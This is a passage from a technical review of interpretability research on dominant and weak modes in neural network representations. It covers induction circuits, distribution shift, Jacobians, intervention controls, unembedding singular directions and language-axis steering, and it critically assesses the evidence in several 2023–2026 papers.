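Park and colleagues found that the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions improved rapidly, and inferred that the model first learns the structure and then uses it. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes that the geometry is a by-product of these circuits. In an induction circuit, previous-token heads copy information from the preceding word, and induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word earlier is a valid neighbour.

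| Heads switched off in Llama-3.1-8B | Probability given to valid neighbours | Grid in the first two components |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | – |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

The third row is the most informative because the grid remains even though the predictions are much worse, so the geometry is not sufficient for good predictions. Arditi also gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbours' vectors, as an idealised previous-token head would. One such step produced a clear grid.

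A ring of 16 words shows why. The average of a wave's two neighbouring values is the wave itself times cos(2πk/16), where k is the number of times it goes round. Adding this average multiplies the wave's variance by

(1 + cos(2πk/16))²

which is 3.7 for k = 1, 2.9 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 8. Before the mixing, any two of the 15 modes hold about 13% of the centred variance. Afterwards, the two slowest waves hold 37%, so PCA shows a ring. The calculation doesn't explain why the grid takes hundreds of words to appear in Llama, since previous-token heads work from the start. Arditi acknowledges this, and also that real heads transform the information they copy.

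Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model does more than copy. They mixed walks on a grid and a ring of the same 16 words and report that both structures appeared in orthogonal subspaces, whereas copying alone should blend them. This part of the evidence is weak because different components of one PCA are always orthogonal, and the researchers leave measuring the subspace angles to future work. In their ring test, the normalised energy should have fallen as the structure formed, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828, with a standard deviation of 0.076.

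The interventions by Kowalyshyn and colleagues are more persuasive. Adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved the predictions 45% of the way from ring to grid, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. They also replaced the final activation in a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt, which made the model favour grid neighbours that had never been adjacent in the ring prompt. But the model had already read the grid walk when it produced that activation, so the activation could already contain a copied answer. They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph work together, which is plausible but not yet established.

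In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use a representation of the whole graph for other tasks. They reproduced the reorganisation in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, then gave the models examples of a rule such as "move two steps down". On the 4 × 4 grid, the models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed the words' coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The models also often failed to continue the walk when a few formatting tokens separated it from their answer, although the geometry during the walk was just as good.

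*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that longer walks on a 6 × 6 lattice make successive activations lie closer to a straight line. This straightening correlates at 0.99 with the logits of valid neighbours. But the correlation uses averages at only five context lengths, and any two quantities that rise steadily with context would correlate strongly.

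### Familiar modes on unfamiliar inputs

Inputs from a new domain can test whether a few modes are enough to describe what a model does. In an early test, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They factorised the second layer's queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences and kept only the strongest modes. With four modes, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still succeeded almost every time, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

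Nesting depth helps explain this failure. One of the strongest modes separates odd from even depths, which is often enough to find the right bracket in familiar sequences, but deeper nesting requires finer distinctions. The training data had at most ten levels of nesting. With eight modes, the simplified model failed on some sequences with 11 or 12 levels that the original model handled correctly.

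Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. After they simplified one head that behaves like an induction head, the model's predictions on repeated words matched the original model's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in the other languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, so not every shift in the input reveals the effect of the missing modes.

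Variance depends partly on the inputs. If a feature is active on 0.1% of tokens in the old domain and 10% in the new one, its variance grows about 90-fold, so a mode that seemed negligible can become dominant. More varied data may not be enough to fix this, because networks can also represent some features more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. When the researchers kept only two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance.

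Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, extend this work to the learned dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Let M be the average of hhᵀ over the activations h in a domain, Π the projection onto its r strongest modes, and γ the eigenvalue gap below those modes. The distance between the old and new subspaces then obeys

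‖Π_new − Π_old‖_F ≤ (2/γ_old) ‖M_new − M_old‖_F

This is a form of the Davis–Kahan theorem. Lim and colleagues also prove that using the old subspace increases the reconstruction error in the new domain by at least (γ_new/2) times the squared distance. The increase therefore depends on the gap between eigenvalues as well as on how far the subspace turns. In two dimensions with eigenvalues 3 and 1, a 30-degree error in the first mode loses 0.5 units of variance. With eigenvalues 2.01 and 1.99, the same error loses only 0.005, because the two modes carry nearly equal variance.

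Lim and colleagues adapt a dictionary by rotating it onto the strongest modes of the new activations and refitting it, while keeping the rule that decides which features are active. They report that this matches or beats retraining at identifying features that affect the model's output. But a feature's direction can change even when its activation pattern does not. As Lim and colleagues acknowledge, its meaning and effects may then change too, so the old label needs checking in the new domain.

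### The Jacobian and its detached relative

The Jacobian J is well suited to predicting the effects of noise in the embedding, because f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ when the change δ is very small. Each singular value of J is the factor by which the network scales changes along the corresponding input direction. If the singular values are 3 and 0.5, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction produces output noise with standard deviations of 0.3 along one direction and 0.05 along the other.

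Replacing a whole word is a much larger change, and the prediction may fail for it. *SALMAN* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares distances between real texts in the first and last layers, and ranks the texts by how much the network stretches or shrinks those distances.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes a "detached" Jacobian by running the model on one text and treating the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the nonlinear parts of the activation functions as constants. This gives a linear map from the input embeddings to the output. When applied to the same text's embeddings, the map reproduces the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

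The Swish function, x·sigmoid(x), shows how the two matrices differ. At x = −2, the sigmoid is 0.119 and the output is −0.238.

| | Slope at x = −2 | Slope times x | Predicted change for x = −1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Jacobian | −0.091 | 0.182 | −0.009 |
| Detached Jacobian | 0.119 | −0.238 | +0.012 |
| Swish itself | – | −0.238 (output) | −0.009 |

The detached version reproduces the output exactly but gets even the sign of the change wrong, so its singular vectors do not show which inputs the model is sensitive to.

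The output vectors are often readable. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.1 8B predicts "Golden". In its middle and later layers, the strongest output vectors decode to words such as "bridge", "Oakland" and "toll", mixed with unrelated fragments. The researcher Golden also finds that a few singular values dominate.

Exact reconstruction is weak evidence for this decomposition, because many matrices map a given input x to a given output y. For example, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y with a single mode and contains no information about how the model works. Readable output vectors are also partly expected, because the output is a linear combination of them and decodes to the predicted word. A useful control would compare the modes with words decoded directly from the activations, to check whether the modes add any information.

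### Do concepts follow a dominant path?

Tian, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Principal Paths*, propose that directions for concepts already exist in the input embeddings and travel through the network along its dominant singular vectors. They collected pairs of texts that differ in one concept and, at each layer, put the differences between the paired activations in a matrix. The path consists of this matrix's first right singular vector at each successive layer. According to their theory, the path changes direction only slightly between layers if the first singular value is much larger than the second and the differences between contexts point in many directions.

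| Model | First singular value divided by second | Average cosine between neighbouring layers | The same cosine with a long shared prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 1.83 | 0.853 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1.76 | 0.847 | 0.763 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.67 | 0.881 | 0.795 |
| Wizard-Vicuna-30B | 1.59 | 0.785 | 0.705 |

These ratios are too small for the theory to guarantee much. If a layer's disturbance has relative size p and the singular values stay similar from one layer to the next, the bound on the sine of the turn is p/(1 − σ₂/σ₁). For σ₁/σ₂ = 1.83 this is 2.2p, so the bound is useless once p exceeds 0.45, because a sine is never greater than 1.

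The cosines correspond to average turns of roughly 28 to 38 degrees per layer. If the turns were independent, even the 27 steps between Qwen's 28 layers would reduce the cosine between the first and last directions to about 0.01. The turns may not be independent, but showing that a path runs through the whole network requires comparing the directions in its first and last layers. Neighbouring layers also resemble each other because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so their similarity is not specific to concepts.

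The shared prefix lowered the cosines by 0.06 to 0.09, but they stayed above 0.7. Varied contexts therefore help to produce a stable path but are not strictly necessary, although Tian and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence that they are. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the longer prompts may account for some of the drop.

The experiments vary the layer and the context but do not add noise to the inputs, so they do not test robustness to noise. Strong amplification of a concept would not guarantee robustness, because in a linear network, noise along the concept's direction grows exactly as much as the concept does. Only noise in less amplified directions becomes relatively weaker. A direct test would add noise of several sizes to the embeddings and measure, at every layer, how well the path still separates the paired texts.

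## Interventions: do dominant modes control what the model does?

A mode can be strong, stable and easy to name without having much effect on the model's output. To find out whether the model uses a mode, researchers have to change the mode and measure how the output changes.

### Variance and sensitivity

Suppose a later part of the network computes a number y = w·h from a representation h. The principal components of h are uncorrelated, so component j contributes

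λⱼ (w·vⱼ)²

to the variance of y. A component with variance 100 and a weight w·v of 0.01 contributes 0.01, while one with variance 1 and a weight of 1 contributes 1. PCA ranks the components by λ alone. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, sums this up as importance = variance × sensitivity.

Salfati kept only the strongest principal components of the residual stream in GPT-2's middle blocks and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

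| Components kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | About 99% | 524 |
| 256 | About 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

The discarded components matter. But massive activations account for most of GPT-2's variance in these blocks, so the eight strongest components may hold little of the text's content. The experiment also doesn't show that these eight are unimportant, because it didn't test removing them and keeping the rest.

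Salfati found that the 128 strongest components of a middle block in Mistral 7B overlap by only 4% with the 128 directions that best predict the last block's output. Chance would give about 3%. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) similarly reports an angle of 84 to 86 degrees between the direction most relevant to the prediction and the axes of largest variance. Unrelated directions would also be nearly perpendicular, so these results suggest that a direction's variance is a poor predictor of its effect on the output, not that strong modes have especially little effect.

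Meaningful directions need not be dominant. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction trained to separate true from false statements accounted for an average of 7.5% of the variance across nine tasks, while the strongest direction perpendicular to it accounted for 26.9%. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), PCA did worse than most other methods in benchmarks on steering models and detecting concepts.

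### How to change a mode

With v as the mode's direction and μ as the average activation, the usual interventions are:

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | h − (v·h)v | Dependence on the mode's average level and its variation |
| Replace by the mean | h − (v·(h − μ))v | Dependence on differences between inputs |
| Scale by c | h + (c − 1)(v·(h − μ))v | Whether strengthening or weakening the mode has a graded effect |
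| Steer | h + cv | Whether a shift along the mode is enough to change the output |

The choice of intervention affects the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, replacing PC1 with its overall mean was harmful, but replacing it with its mean at each position was not. Steering and scaling can also push a mode beyond its natural range, as happened with the amplified gender modes in GPT-2.

Each intervention needs to be compared with a change of the same length in a random direction. If a mode holds 20% of the variance in a 1,000-dimensional space, replacing it by its mean changes the squared length 200 times as much as replacing a typical random direction does. Without rescaling, the mode could appear special just because the change was about 14 times as long. It is still useful to report both rescaled and unscaled results, because in the example of y = w·h, changes of equal length compare only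 the sensitivities (w·v)², while unscaled replacements compare the full products λ(w·v)².

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes a partial control of this kind. Removing a fitted direction at all 80 layers of a language model reduced a behaviour the paper calls derailing from 21 to 9 of 50 answers in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although it changed the wording of 42 and 44 answers. The control is partial because the two removals probably changed the model's activations by different amounts.

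A direction can also carry information without having the expected effect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a small model that did worse than chance at choosing between two names. A direction in its activations encoded whether a name had already appeared, and this seemed a likely cause of the errors. Subtracting that direction lowered accuracy from 31.7% to 29.0% instead of raising it, and subtracting four times as much lowered it to 23.0%.

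Probes, which are trained classifiers or regressions, can make the opposite mistake to PCA by giving too much weight to low-variance components. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses why directions from unregularised regression often fail under intervention. The regression weight on a principal component is its covariance with the target divided by its variance. If the target has standard deviation 1, a component with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9 with the target gets a weight of 0.9. A component with standard deviation 0.01 and correlation 0.1 gets a weight of 0.001/0.0001 = 10. The fitted direction then lies 85 degrees from the component that carries nearly all the information. A small penalty on large weights, equivalent to adding 0.01 to each variance, reduces this angle to 6 degrees.

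### Small changes to the logits

The final activation is a good place to compare the size of a change with its effect, because no later layer can compensate. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, measures a change δℓ in the logits in two ways. The logit distance D counts every token equally:

D = Σ (δℓₜ − average of δℓ)²

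The second measure, F, weights each token t by its predicted probability pₜ:

F = ½ Σ pₜ (δℓₜ − Σ pₛ δℓₛ)²

For small changes, F approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a predicted distribution has moved.

Suppose a sentence about pouring milk can end in "cup" or "glass", and the model gives each a probability of one half. The following changes have practically the same logit distance:

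| Change in the logits | D | F |
|---|---|---|
| "Cup" up by 0.5, "glass" down by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Both up by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One very unlikely word up by 0.5, another down by 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0 |

In the first row, D = 0.5² + 0.5² and F = ½(½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.5²). The probability of "cup" rises from 50% to 73%, and the exact divergence is 0.120. The other two changes barely change the prediction.

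Xu tested ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Each model read 1,536 documents of 128 tokens. Xu used 512 of the documents to calculate the average final activation and the other 1,024 to measure effects. Xu sorted the unembedding's singular directions by singular value and divided them into twenty bands of equal size, then replaced the activation's component in one band with its average and compared the result with the same replacement in eight random subspaces, rescaled to equal length in every document.

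In all ten models, changes in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values (the bottom band) moved the logits less than random changes did. But on average they changed the prediction several times as much, for example 3.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B and 4.1 times as much in Qwen3-1.7B. They replaced the most probable token in 25 to 48% of documents, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes.

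A minority of documents accounts for most of this average. The total change in the prediction was larger than under random changes in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model. The tenth of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for 63 to 115% of the summed excess. A figure above 100% means that the bottom band did less damage than random changes across the other documents combined.

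To locate the effect, Xu calculated F/D for every band relative to random changes and called the result the consequence spectrum. It stays within about a factor of two of the random value for most bands, then rises steeply over the last few. The ratio is high when the probable tokens differ along a direction that hardly separates the rest of the vocabulary. Small singular values alone can't cause the rise, because for a change along a single direction, F and D both contain the same factor σ², which cancels in the ratio.

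The two most probable tokens differed unusually strongly within the bottom band, but much of this is a general property of common tokens. The share of the difference between two tokens that lay in the band was 7 to 11 times as large for random pairs of common tokens as for pairs drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the two most probable tokens, the share was only 29 to 59% larger than for the random common pairs. The band therefore mainly separates common tokens from one another, with a smaller contribution that depends on the context.

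Xu found some evidence using naturally occurring values, by replacing one document's bottom-band component with that of another. The model's top prediction for the second document was its second choice for the first. In nine of the ten models, the swap closed a median of 15 to 54% of the gap between the two documents' log-odds for their top-predicted tokens, beyond the effect of random replacements.

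Although the bottom band is weak in the weight matrix, in the layers just before the output it holds 1.5 to 6.6 times as much of the activations' variance as expected from its number of directions. Dominant modes matter too, since removing the top band raised the loss about as much as removing the bottom band, or more, in every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Changes along the activations' strongest principal components altered the prediction 2.0 to 7.6 times as much as random changes of equal length. The experiment is therefore evidence against discarding weak directions of the unembedding, but it doesn't show that strong modes are irrelevant. It covers only the final activation, and Xu did not test whether individual directions have semantic meaning.

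### Removing the strongest components of a layer

Strong components can affect what a model writes, at least at some layers. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) used centred kernel alignment to find the layers whose activations differ most from their neighbours'. Changes to these layers during fine-tuning also had the most important effects on the model's behaviour, since restoring their original weights raised the loss on the new task more than restoring other layers did.

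They removed the strongest principal components at one such layer, layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Without PC1, 87% of the answers kept their meaning. The main difference was in format; for example, the model left out a stock introduction. In an example with the top three components removed, the model explained and assessed each option instead of summarising its reasons in a conclusion. Removing ten components had little further effect. The same removals at layers 6 and 20 did not change the final answers.

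The dependence on the layer is interesting, but the main experiments include no random changes of equal length. This control is especially important because removing the top three components, by construction, changes the centred activations more on average than removing any other three directions. The knowledge-editing filter for LLaMA3-8B lacked a similar control. The claim about format is supported by counts, but the claim about reasoning relies on an example.

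### Steering a language axis

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) includes the missing control for a mode with a clear meaning. The experiments cover seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters and language pairs drawn from English, Chinese and Spanish. At each layer, Srivastav ran PCA on sentences in two languages and chose, from the 150 strongest components, the one that best separated the languages. The language axis is therefore among the stronger modes but may not be PC1.

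Steering added a multiple of the average distance between the two languages along this axis. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, the results were:

| Starting language and target | Language axis | Random direction, equal length |
|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 99.4% Chinese characters | 2.7% |
| Chinese to English | 0.1% Chinese characters | 86.6% |

This is strong evidence that the direction matters, although the steps were five times the average distance between the languages. Smaller steps sometimes worked too. At layer 20, a step equal to the average distance switched Spanish output to Chinese. In some larger Qwen models, random changes also made Chinese output drift towards English.

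The evidence that the axis is necessary is weaker. When Srivastav replaced the language component with its mean in early and middle layers, about 89% of the characters Qwen wrote were still Chinese. At the last layer, the same replacement reduced this to 17.6%. But the mean includes both languages equally, so the replacement moves a Chinese activation about halfway towards English, which may partly explain the shift to English. Srivastav concludes that the axis is part of a more distributed representation, not the model's only record of the language.

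Steering a model's language can impair its other abilities. On 200 school science questions, moderate steering made Qwen reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Much of the loss came from answers in an unusable format, since accuracy among the valid answers was 92.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers, yet it would have scored higher than moderate steering on a test that measured only the output language.

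### Weak modes in a recurrent network

A weak mode may correct errors made by stronger ones. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (Hawes and Nolan, 2026) studies networks that feed their activations back through the same weight matrix at every time step. The main example is a 512-neuron network that controls an agent on a track. The agent earns a reward by stopping in a particular zone. On half of the trials no cue marks the zone, so the agent has to estimate its location from its speed.

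The first two principal components of the activity encode location and control stopping. When Hawes and Nolan fixed them at values typical of places far from the reward zone, the agent never stopped. At values typical of places just before the zone, it stopped all along the track. Performance without the cue fell by 93% when they held the sixth component at its mean, even though that component explains only 4.1% of the variance and the activity stayed within its usual range.

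Hawes and Nolan then factorised the recurrent weights. With only the five strongest modes, the agent earned more than 75% of the rewards at the speeds used in training, but it needed at least 224 modes to exceed 99%. At half the usual speed and without the cue, the agent earned no rewards even with 128 modes. The two strongest modes keep an estimate of location, and a sudden change in speed introduces an error into it. The complete network corrects this error at the next time step, but a network with only two modes does not.

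Cutting the connections from the weaker modes to either of the two strongest modes reduced rewards to zero when the cue was absent. Performance stayed above 99% when connections into the weaker modes were cut instead. This comparison supports the proposed correction mechanism much better than truncation alone does, because the weak modes are collectively large. The first two singular values average 5.2 times the mean of the others. If those two values are about equal, the other 510 modes account for at least 90% of the sum of the squared weights. A low-rank approximation that keeps only the dominant modes therefore removes most of the matrix by this measure.

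### Simple features take up more variance

In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues argue that variance can be misleading even when a network uses two features equally. They trained a small feedforward network to report an easy feature, which is a linear function of the input, and a hard one, which is highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new data, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

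Two features with different variances can produce equally reliable outputs because the final weights can compensate for the difference. If a network encodes one feature as ±3 and another as ±1, output weights of ⅓ and 1 turn both into ±1. The first feature has nine times the variance, but replacing either feature with its mean removes the same amount of output. If both features were instead changed by the same distance, the second would appear three times as influential.

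One cause of the imbalance is that networks usually learn easy features first. The gap narrows when researchers train the hard feature beforehand. Another cause is that a nonlinear feature can have several internal representations that are not linear transformations of one another. For example, a network can compute exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, with several different sets of intermediate boundaries. Spreading the computation over these sets leaves less variance that directly follows the final answer. The original experiments, described in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

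The bias also affects comparisons between models. When Lampinen and colleagues compared similarity matrices, a network trained on both tasks looked much like one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Some networks trained on identical hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks. Representational similarity therefore doesn't reliably show whether two networks perform the same tasks.

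The term "bias" is debatable, since a nonlinear computation does have a different internal structure. The experiments show that features a model uses equally can have unequal variance, but they use artificial tasks with known features, so they don't measure how often a language model's important distinctions have low variance.

### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

One response is to include the effect on the output before looking for modes. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, call their version CODEC. For an output y, such as the score of the predicted class, a simple estimate of hidden unit j's contribution is

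cⱼ = hⱼ × ∂y/∂hⱼ

A large activation contributes nothing by this measure if small changes to it don't affect y. Melander and colleagues mostly use integrated gradients, which averages the derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual input. They put the contributions for many inputs in a matrix and train a sparse autoencoder to find groups of units that act together.

Researchers applied CODEC to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images. For each class, they selected the mode that correlated best with it and removed the channels with the largest weights in that mode. Removing channels selected from contribution modes damaged the chosen class more selectively than removing those selected from activation modes. Contribution modes also worked better when the researchers kept only the selected channels. This advantage is partly expected, because the contributions include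 information about the output that the activations lack.

The results were weaker in an image transformer. In some layers, activation modes correlated better with the classes than contribution modes did, but contribution modes were more useful for removing a class. In the deeper half of the network, removing activation modes hurt other classes more than the intended one, so removing a mode with a clear semantic label did not always have the expected effect.

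A unit's contribution depends on the method and the chosen output. Suppose the output y is h₁ + h₂, capped at 1, and both activations are 1. Activation times gradient gives each unit a contribution of 0, because a small change to either has no effect on y. Integrated gradients gives each unit 0.5 if the path starts at zero. Deleting either unit leaves y at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0. No single contribution per unit describes all these outcomes, so researchers need to test groups of units directly.

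The extra calculations are practical for moderate samples. For ResNet-50, integrated gradients took 4.1 hours and activation times gradient took 1.3 hours, followed by three to seven minutes of autoencoder training per layer. On Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, a 128-token text took about 8 seconds with integrated gradients and 0.7 seconds with activation times gradient. Melander and colleagues measured only running time on the language model. They did not find its contribution modes or test the effect of removing them.

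A second response keeps the original directions but ranks them by their effect on predictions. Xu estimated the average F that results from replacing the activations' component along each singular direction of the unembedding with its mean. This estimate combines how much activations vary along a direction with how sensitive the prediction is to it. Dropping the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than dropping a random subspace of the same size, while dropping the 20% with the smallest estimated effect raised it by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less.

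The ranking needs only one pass over the 512 calibration documents, but it considers directions separately and may miss interactions. Another method, which minimised the average logit error on real activations without weighting tokens by probability, did even better in most models. The original ranking may therefore have failed mainly because it ignored how the activations vary. In earlier layers, an analyst would also need derivatives through the rest of the network, and Xu did not test whether the approach works there.

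Neither approach replaces an intervention on a named semantic mode. To test the animal–plant mode, an analyst could give "canary" a typical plant's score on that mode and check whether the model becomes more likely to predict that a canary has roots and less likely to predict that it can move.
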